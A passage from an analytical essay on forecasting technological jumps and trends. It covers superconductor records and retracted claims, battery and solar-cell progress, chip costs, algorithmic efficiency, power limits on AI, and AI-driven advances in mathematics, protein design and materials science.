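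Forecasters had more warning of these records than of YBCO. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate fastest, which raises Θ in the BCS formula. Theorists proposed it as a high-temperature superconductor decades ago, and by the 2010s they could calculate which hydrogen compounds would be stable. They predicted superconductivity in a calcium hydride in 2012, and experimenters confirmed it a decade later. Before making its compound, the team that set the 2025 record had calculated a transition temperature of 296 K at 2.5 million atmospheres. Such calculations work because the hydrides follow the BCS mechanism. Sadovskii regards the hydrides as the experimental refutation of the 1972 limit. The copper ceramics probably rely on a different mechanism, and Chu wrote in 2017 that physicists had no commonly accepted theory of it.

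The right chart for a forecast depends on its purpose. Since the 1990s, the record superconducting temperature has risen by 134 K if any pressure is allowed, but by 18 K at ordinary pressure. Forecasts about power cables need the ordinary-pressure record, because cables cannot run at 2.6 million atmospheres, the pressure at which the higher record was set.

### Claims that did not survive

A chart of claimed superconducting temperatures would have reached room temperature too early. In October 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and colleagues announced superconductivity at 287 K in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen. *Nature* later retracted the paper, as Chemistry World reported. In March 2023 the group reported a room-temperature superconductor made of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen. *Nature* retracted that paper in November, the group's third prominent retraction, according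 to Science News. Also in 2023, a claim that a lead-based material called LK-99 superconducts at room temperature spread on social media. Experts have since largely agreed that it does not superconduct, according to *Room-temperature superconductor study retracted by Nature* (2023), an AFP report.

False claims like these are a particular problem for a measure that a single result can change. The best protection is to wait for other laboratories to reproduce a record. Groups around the world quickly reproduced the 1987 YBCO result, so waiting would have delayed a forecaster only briefly.

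### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries have had no comparable leap. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2021 that the inflation-adjusted price of lithium-ion cells per unit of energy stored had fallen by about 97% since Sony began selling them in 1991. The price fell by an average of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, and by about 20% for each doubling of the total amount sold, as Wright's law would suggest.

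BloombergNEF, a research company, surveys the price of complete battery packs. The average price, adjusted for inflation, fell by 89% between 2010 and 2020, from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour to $137. It rose by 7% in 2022, when battery metals became expensive, fell by 20% in 2024, and reached $108 in 2025. Each of these sizeable yearly swings amounts to less than two years of progress at the long-run rate.

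Energy density, the energy a battery stores for its weight, has improved more slowly. Sony's first cells held about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and the cells in long-range electric cars now hold 250 to 300, an increase of 3% to 4% a year. The slower pace matters much more for aircraft, which have to lift their batteries, than for grid storage. Ziegler and Trancik found that counting energy density as part of the service a battery provides raised the estimated rate of improvement from 13% to 17% a year.

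### Solar cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy it turns into electricity. The record efficiency is a maximum, like the superconducting record, but it has risen gradually. The table covers four kinds of cell.

| Type of cell | Start | End | Average gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 25.0% in 1999 | 27.8% in 2025 | 0.1 |
| Perovskite | 3.8% in 2009 | 25.2% in 2019 | 2.1 |
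| Perovskite on top of silicon | 28.0% in 2018 | 34.9% in 2025 | 1.0 |
| Best of any type, under concentrated light | 40.7% in 2006 | 47.6% in 2022 | 0.4 |

Perovskites are a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit from solution as thin films. In ten years, the efficiency of perovskite cells rose about as much as silicon's had in the 45 years after the first practical silicon cell, which had an efficiency of about 6% in 1954. This rapid rise never showed in the overall efficiency record because perovskites started far below the leaders. Complex cells with several layers of costly materials, working under focused sunlight, held the record throughout. By 2025 perovskites had reached only about 27%, a sign that their S-curve was levelling off.

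For solar cells built on silicon, which matter most to ordinary buyers, record efficiency rose about 0.1 percentage points a year while the cells used silicon alone. In 2018 a cell with a perovskite layer on top of silicon passed the best silicon cell, and the record has since risen about ten times as fast. A forecaster could have predicted this change in slope by following perovskites while they still trailed silicon.

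The levelling off was also predictable, because a cell made of one light-absorbing material can convert at most about 34% of ordinary sunlight, and silicon at most about 29%. Some of the light carries too little energy for the material to absorb, and some carries more than the material can use. A cell with a second layer can exceed this limit because the layer uses a different part of the light. The supposed 30 K ceiling for superconductors was less secure because it rested on assumptions about how strongly vibrations could bind electrons in a stable material. A ceiling that follows from counting energy deserves far more trust in a forecast than one that assumes a particular mechanism is the only one.

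### One compound or many parts

A superconductor's transition temperature is a property of a single compound, so one laboratory with a tiny sample of the right material can set a record regardless of progress elsewhere in the field. The search also covers a huge number of possible compounds, and neither the number tested nor the time since the last success helps much in predicting when somebody will discover a new family. Machine learning may speed up the testing, and Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) reports two discoveries made with it.

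The cost of a battery pack includes the materials for two electrodes, the liquid between them, the casing, the electronics, the labour and the factory. If one material accounts for 30% of the cost and somebody finds a free substitute, the total falls by 30%. That equals about two and a half years of progress if costs fall 13% a year. Ten years of progress at once would require a 75% fall, and no single part makes up that much of the cost. Improvements to the separate parts also average out, and most of them arrive as factories gain experience, so the total changes smoothly.

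Forecasters should allow for a large jump when one component could change most of the measure. If the largest component accounts for only a third of the total, they can put an upper limit on the jump before knowing anything about the discovery.

### From discovery to use

In 1988, Bednorz told *Physics World* that "It is better to keep the optimism on a low level" (Cartwright 2018, *Temperatures rising*). His caution was justified for applications. YBCO is a ceramic, and current flows mainly along certain layers of its crystal, so a useful wire needs those layers to line up over its whole length. The bismuth ceramic was easier to roll into shape and became the first generation of high-temperature wire, but it carries less current. Manufacturers began selling long YBCO tapes in about 2006. In 2017, Chu wrote that companies could make kilometre-long ribbons but that commercially viable devices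 were not yet available.

| Material | Laboratory result | First commercial product | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery cathode | 1980 | 1991 | 11 |
| Perovskite solar cell | 2009 | 2024 | 15 |
| YBCO tape | 1987 | about 2006 | about 19 |

These are success stories, so typical delays are probably longer. The thallium ceramic held the temperature record in 1988, but Chu and colleagues report that it is soft and hard to make, which has limited its use. They still consider YBCO the best ceramic for applications, although several others superconduct at higher temperatures. So a higher record doesn't necessarily bring useful wire closer.

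A forecaster advising a power company should predict when wire will become cheap enough per unit of current carried. Until about 2036, that depends almost entirely on materials that already exist. Even if someone discovered a room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor tomorrow, delays like those in the table would put the first products between 2037 and 2045. The forecaster can therefore make a useful ten-year forecast from the price of existing wire, even if the discovery date is very uncertain. A research funder choosing which families of compounds to search needs to forecast the discovery itself, and for that the long plateau after 1993 is as relevant as the jump of 1987.

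## Fields that AI depends on: chips, algorithms and power

Forecasts of AI usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns. A company can get more out of training by spending more, by buying better chips or by using more efficient algorithms, and the gains multiply:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

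An AI forecast therefore includes forecasts for the chip industry and for computer science. It also depends on electricity, because a company cannot use chips without the power to run them.

### How chip makers kept to a schedule

The number of transistors on a leading chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, and the industry planned much of that regularity. A chip factory needs printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools from many suppliers, and these products all have to work at the same tiny scale in the same year. In 1992 American chip companies began publishing a joint roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It listed the feature sizes that chips would need up to 15 years ahead, and its editors marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. The last edition came out in 2016, when only a few companies could still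 afford to make the most advanced chips.

The planners set target sizes and dates, and engineers changed their methods several times to meet them. Flat transistors leak current when they become very small. In 2012 Intel began selling chips whose transistors stand up as thin fins, so the gate, which switches the current, controls the channel from three sides. In 2022 Samsung began making transistors whose gate surrounds the channel.

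The way factories print circuits on chips also changed. Older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines. The industry had hoped to use extreme-ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but factories only adopted it at scale around 2019. In the meantime they printed the finest layers in several passes with the older light, and transistor counts kept rising, so the delay of more than ten years hardly showed in the trend.

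The trend in clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second, did not last as long. Clock speed rose about 30-fold in the 1990s and then nearly stopped rising around 2005, because shrinking transistors no longer cut the heat they produced. A forecaster who extended the 1990s trend to 2020 would have been more than a hundred times too high. The same industry produced a steady trend and a sharp bend in the same decade, but the whole industry had planned around only the steady trend. That planning also took a growing amount of research effort on chips, which Bloom and colleagues found had risen 18-fold.

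### The price of AI chips

AI companies care more about operations per dollar than about transistors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. Calculations with longer numbers count as more bit-operations. An exponential curve fitted to all the quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

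At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 21 months. For graphics processors in general, it doubled about every two and a half years up to 2021, so AI chips seem to be improving faster than their predecessors. Over five years, 49% annual growth multiplies performance per dollar by 7.3, and the ends of the interval give 4.7 and 12.6. That range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

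AI chips improve in steps. Epoch AI attributes most of the gain to new generations, each more expensive but far more powerful than the last. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, in 2025 dollars. The trend looks smooth partly because it averages over all the AI chips, old and new, that customers bought in a quarter.

### How to measure an algorithm's progress

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, as its target. By 2019 the best methods could match it with 44 times less compute, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law would have improved hardware 11-fold in the same period. Because the two gains multiply, matching AlexNet should have become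 about 480 times cheaper.

AlexNet's accuracy is an old target, though, and language models outgrow each new benchmark within a year or two. Ho and colleagues got round this with their single scale of capability, which they built from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

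To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They found three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, roughly two-thirds of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

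| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The sixfold figure averages estimates that differ by a factor of five. Ho and colleagues distrust the third family, whose low k they could not explain. Without it, the gain would be four- or fivefold. They also assume that a new idea saves the same share of compute at every scale, but they lacked the data to test this.

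Price data lead to a similar estimate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.5, better software and smaller models would account for a factor of roughly 3 to 7. The comparison is loose because prices also depend on profit margins and because the cost of running a model differs from the cost of training it.

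### Was compute growing as fast as people thought?

The frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale rose by 0.55 units a year. If algorithms supplied 0.30 of that, compute supplied the other 0.25, and at their value of k, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a similar rate from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, since doubling every five months amounts to 5.3-fold growth a year.

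In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures that put this rate in doubt. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25. Growth of 4.5-fold a year from that level would have reached nearly 2 × 10^27 by 2026, about 18 times Kaplan's upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models.

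The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Even so, the efficiency estimates need revising. They depend only on how fast compute grew, so an error that was the same size every year would not affect them. But if outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, they have attributed to compute some gains that came from algorithms. In the extreme case of no growth in compute, efficiency would have to rise 26-fold a year to explain the same 0.55 units. The true rate is probably somewhat above sixfold a year.

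### Whether single ideas hide inside the total

In most of computer science, algorithms improve in rare, large steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. On average, a family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year.

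The best example is the problem of finding the optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. With the obvious method, the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the list. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose steps grow with the square of the length, and the same year two other researchers found one for a special case whose steps grow only slightly faster than the length. No one has found a faster exact method since.

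Algorithms also improved faster on larger problems. For problems with a thousand items, 18% of the families improved faster than hardware, and the median family improved by 6% a year. For a billion items, 43% improved faster than hardware, and the median was 28% a year. These figures ignore fixed overheads, which seldom grew when algorithms improved. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception. An OpenAI proof settled its theoretical limit in November 2026, but overheads have made many of its record-setting methods useless in practice.

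Sherry and Thompson studied exact algorithms, which always find the correct answer, but neural networks have no such algorithm. Training a network also combines many techniques, for choosing data, arranging the layers, adjusting the parameters and splitting the work between chips. Improvements to these techniques can average out, as improvements to a battery pack do, so overall progress should be smoother than in a typical family of algorithms.

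Progress in AI capabilities has still sped up at least once, apparently because of one idea. From late 2024, companies released reasoning models, which they train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier of AI capabilities and found that its slope nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the change came in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, and their method wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics, and attributed it to reasoning models.

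The effect was small when measured in years of earlier progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the scale in June 2024, and three months later OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 2.16. The difference is equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute, but to only one year of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the three months between the models leaves a jump of nine months. A forecaster who had extended the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, according to Ho and colleagues, and would have kept falling behind by about a year for every year that passed.

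If progress is sixfold a year, an idea that cut training compute tenfold would amount to only 1.3 years of progress, and a ten-year jump would need an idea that cut it by a factor of 60 million. The smooth overall trend therefore hides single large ideas, which appear as changes in slope or as a lead of a few months.

The choice of metric can hide sudden jumps completely. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the trial-and-error stage of training begins. A breakthrough in that later stage, such as reasoning, wouldn't change the loss. The newest points on Anthropic's charts show changes in both loss and capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, describes an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and markedly greater capability than the best released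 one. One such point isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from the start of a faster trend.

### Power

Electricity is the part of the forecast with a physical limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Its November 2026 outlook projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 16% growth a year, far slower than any of the trends above.

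The power used by the largest training runs has been doubling every year, according to AI Index figures reported by Space War. If the largest training site draws one gigawatt today, five more doublings would bring it to 32 gigawatts, nearly two-thirds of Great Britain's peak demand. One site's power use can grow faster than total power use for a while, as its share rises, but not for long at this rate.

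Grids are slow to expand. In *Data centers and AI*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports from the IEA's outlook that developers build a data centre in two or three years, while a high-voltage line or a new substation takes about twice as long. The 93 large AI sites under construction will need around 50 gigawatts, and in several markets the announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system's peak demand.

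A hypothetical region illustrates how such a delay affects a growth curve. Developers there want 40% more power every year, but the grid operator can connect at most five extra gigawatts a year.

| Year | Power that developers want (GW) | Power they get (GW) | Growth in power they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | 26% |
| 4 | 38 | 29 | 21% |
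| 5 | 54 | 34 | 17% |

For two years the limit has almost no visible effect, but extending the early trend would give a forecast about 60% too high by year 5. Growth turns from exponential to linear because the operator builds lines at a constant rate, not because demand has changed.

This kind of bend is easier to foresee than a new algorithm. If a line takes four to six years to build, most of the lines that will serve data centres in 2030 are already under construction or in a queue, and a forecaster can count them. The IEA's projection of total use is less informative, because it could hold even if sites opened late or ran half empty. Developers expect to add about 120 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which would use some 1,050 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity, twice the projected increase.

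Companies can sometimes avoid the queue for a grid connection, for instance by generating their own power on site or building where the grid has room. These options make the limit on growth less strict, but they cost money, which also slows growth.

### A five-year forecast

In the central estimates, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute is forecast to grow 27-fold a year and about 14 million-fold in five years. In the table, halving a growth rate means that each doubling takes twice as long.

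| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute after five years | Gain in capability (units) | Years to match the first row's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4.5-fold | 6-fold | 14 million-fold | 2.8 | 5 |
| Compute growth halves | 2.1-fold | 6-fold | 330,000-fold | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Efficiency growth halves | 4.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 160,000-fold | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Both halve | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold | 3,800-fold | 1.4 | 10 |

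Halving one rate cuts effective compute 43- or 88-fold, but the capability arrives less than two years late. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is therefore much more reliable than a forecast of effective compute in a given year.

Uncertainty about k affects the forecast only if one of the two trends changes. If both continue, the forecast is 0.55 units a year, whatever the split between them. Halving compute growth delays the five-year level by about ten months with the LLaMA 3.1 value of k and by about 21 months with the LLaMA 2 value.

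The second row deserves more weight than a pessimistic scenario usually gets. Compute that grows 4.5-fold a year grows about 1,850-fold in five years. Chips that improve 49% a year would provide a 7.3-fold increase over that time, so spending on the largest run (or its length) would have to rise 250-fold. A $100 million run would become a $25 billion one. With compute growth halved, spending would rise only sixfold. Companies could plausibly afford that, and grids could plausibly supply the power.

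Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use chips and power, so the table's assumption that the two rates are independent is wrong. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a company with half its planned research compute would make software progress at 73% of the planned speed, and a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 3.7-fold. A power shortage would therefore move a forecast from the first row towards the last.

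Some ideas also give their full benefit only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves 10% of the compute in small runs and makes large ones four times as efficient. If such ideas are common, efficiency gains would slow when runs stopped growing, even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

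Growth in AI's own contribution to research has the opposite effect. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after counting the extra research compute that Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers supplied. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine AI's share. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on chips or power would considerably slow improvement in Anthropic's algorithms, whereas if METR's figure is right, they would keep improving quickly without much more of either.

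## Fields that AI could speed up

AI already speeds up research on AI, and similar tools are reaching other fields. In each field, AI could cause a level jump by quickly using up a stock of overlooked discoveries, or a change of slope by making every later project faster. It could also speed up one step so much that another becomes the bottleneck, in which case the first burst of progress would not reliably predict later progress.

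The earliest evidence of AI speeding up a field comes from mathematics, because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. Researchers can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. The table's first and last scores come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The middle two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

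| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

A score cannot pass 100%, so it makes more sense to extend the trend in the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds rose about 12-fold in the eight months to March 2026. At that rate, the score in September would have been about 79%, so progress seems to have sped up.

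Some of the speed-up may come from repairs to the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could have scored on any of those 19, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers came from 29 sound problems, and the same calculation would give about 94% for September, within two problems of the actual result. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but this probably did not inflate the scores much, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 25% of those it could.

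Scores on the test have reached the maximum, so forecasters now have to count solved open problems instead. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten, which took about $2,000 of computing at the company's own prices. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. That settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had been checked with the proof-checking software Lean. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a model that began training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

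On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a formal proof, but about 45% of all the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof.

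The apparently explosive growth in the number of math problems on which AI has made progress, from ten to 100 to 372 in about two months, depends on when one company chose to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians had built up that list over decades. The remaining problems are harder for the model than those it has finished, so the number of solved problems will level off unless better models arrive or people pose good new questions at a similar rate.

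### The matrix-multiplication exponent

Matrix multiplication is a single problem with a long numerical record, so it gives a clearer measure of the jump. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can reach. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.807 steps, where 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

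| Date | Lowest proven exponent |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | 2.780 |
| 1981 | 2.522, later 2.496 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

The last step lowered the exponent by 0.121, and its size in years depends on the period used to estimate the earlier rate.

| Period | Average fall per year | Jump size in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1990 | 0.0206 | 6 |
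| 1969 to 2024 | 0.0079 | 15 |
| 1990 to 2024 | 0.00012 | 990 |

A forecaster in 2024 would have used the trend in the last row. Improvements since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain", as the computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). Against that trend, 990 years is a fair measure of the surprise. The figure is so large because progress had almost stopped, as it had in explosives before nuclear weapons.

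The 15-year figure is a better guide to how unusual such a step is in the field's whole history. Large jumps had happened before AI, as in 1981, when Arnold Schönhage cut the exponent by 0.258 in one step. That was more than twice the fall in 2026 and about 90 years ahead of the slow progress of the 1970s. Le Gall, Andris Ambainis and Yuval Filmus had also proved that a wide class of variants of the standard approach could never get the exponent below 2.3078, which suggested that the slow trend would need a new idea to continue for long.

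Researchers also applied AI to the old approach, with little effect. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and refines programs, to improve the numerical search behind the 2024 record. They raised the number of adjustable quantities from about 25,000 to seven million and lowered the exponent by 0.000162. This equals 1.3 years of progress at the slow rate, and it came about two years after the previous record. The jump two months later came from a different method.

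OpenAI's model found that method, and Pass (2026) independently gave a more explicit version in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. It starts from a way to multiply many polynomials with few multiplications. To multiply the polynomials P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on by the same polynomial A, a computer multiplies A by differences such as P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃, where z is the polynomials' variable. When the computer shifts the results and adds them up, everything cancels except the first and last products, and it can work out the others from the first. The gap between those two products has room for part of one extra product. This gives c + 2 results from c multiplications, although the inputs are slightly longer.

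Pass repeats the step in many variables and turns it into a rule like Strassen's for large blocks. For a given c, the method can get as close as desired to the exponent

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, below the best result from decades of work on the old approach. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can bring the matrix multiplication exponent below 9/4, along with a Lean formalisation of the exponent. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). If the proof holds, the October step was a one-time jump to the limit, and a forecaster who took it for the start of a faster trend would have been wrong within eight weeks.

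The jump also does not make real programs faster. For a matrix with a million rows, the new exponent implies about a fifth as many steps as the August record. But the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, and Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because that constant is enormous. Ordinary software uses the schoolbook method or, for larger matrices, Strassen's, so the 990-year jump would not appear on a chart of how long computers take to multiply two matrices.

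### Reading the proofs

Once proofs are easy to find and check, people still have to understand them and decide what to do with them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI model's proof that starts where Yuen's earlier paper stopped. Yuen presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. Yuen also finds the model's published reasoning opaque.

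The November paper on matrices shows how slow reading can delay recognition of a result. To prove its main result, the model first proved that any circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, this was the first result of its kind, but nobody at OpenAI had pointed it out, and two outside mathematicians noticed it only after publication.

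Reading 722 manuscripts would take about 30 years of one person's work if two specialists spent a week on each. Finding the solutions in August cost about $200 per problem, probably less than the cost of a day of a specialist's time. AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians that formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, worries about "the long-term prospects for deep human understanding of mathematics". In June, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that the models lacked broader agendas of their own.

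How much this slows mathematics is uncertain. A proof that Lean has checked can support further proofs before anyone understands it, and models can help explain what other models wrote. Specialists can also work quickly when a result matters to them. Pass, for example, finished the explicit version on 30 October, four weeks after OpenAI released the bound of 9/4. Most of the other manuscripts concern problems that far fewer people would set aside their own work to study.

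### What one fast step does to the whole

A short formula gives the effect of speeding up part of a project. It is known in computing as Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

When AI speeds up one step of a project, the overall speedup depends on the share of the project's time that step used to take and on how many times faster it has become. Suppose a five-year project spends 60% of its time on design and analysis, and AI makes that part 100 times faster. Three years of work shrink to 11 days, but the remaining two years stay the same, so the whole project is about 2.5 times faster.

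| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, a tool that is ten times faster brings most of the possible gain, and later improvements to the tool add very little. A forecaster who saw research double in speed and expected it to double again would be too optimistic. To speed research up further, AI has to take over more of the steps. Brain mapping would meet the same limit if proofreading took no time but imaging stayed as slow as it is now.

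The formula assumes that the steps come one after another and that people do not reorganise the work. But people can often reorganise it, for instance by running experiments in parallel or skipping one that a good prediction has made unnecessary. The formula also leaves out quality. A better design step may produce candidates that fail less often, which saves time in the steps that AI does not touch.

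### Proteins, crystals and a disowned study

Biologists can quickly test whether a designed protein binds to its target. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. For each of the five targets, some proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, gave a success rate of about 11%.

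At an 11% success rate, about 90 designs should yield ten that bind. In 2023, *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues) reported a higher rate, 19% on five targets, using a specialised tool. That was about a hundred times the rate of older methods. The two rates are hard to compare because the targets and tests differed, but the jump in design seems to have come in 2023. The 2026 result matters because researchers may no longer need a separate tool for each kind of problem. Like AlphaFold's accurate structures, neither result removes the need for the patient trials that hold up new drugs.

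In materials science, Google DeepMind's GNoME uses a neural network to predict which crystals would be stable. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the predictions, and the network learns from the results. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 2.2 million new structures, including about 381,000 that were the most promising. Only about 48,000 stable crystals were known before. DeepMind called the 2.2 million structures nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

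The 800-year figure refers to predictions, and chemists have disputed their value. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on familiar materials, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. Still, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, so the network does find real crystals. But that is about 0.2% of the 381,000, and a stable crystal may not be useful.

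The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to automate the next step, making the crystals. Its robots mixed and heated powders, measured the products and adjusted the recipes. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The group thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had placed those atoms in a regular order.

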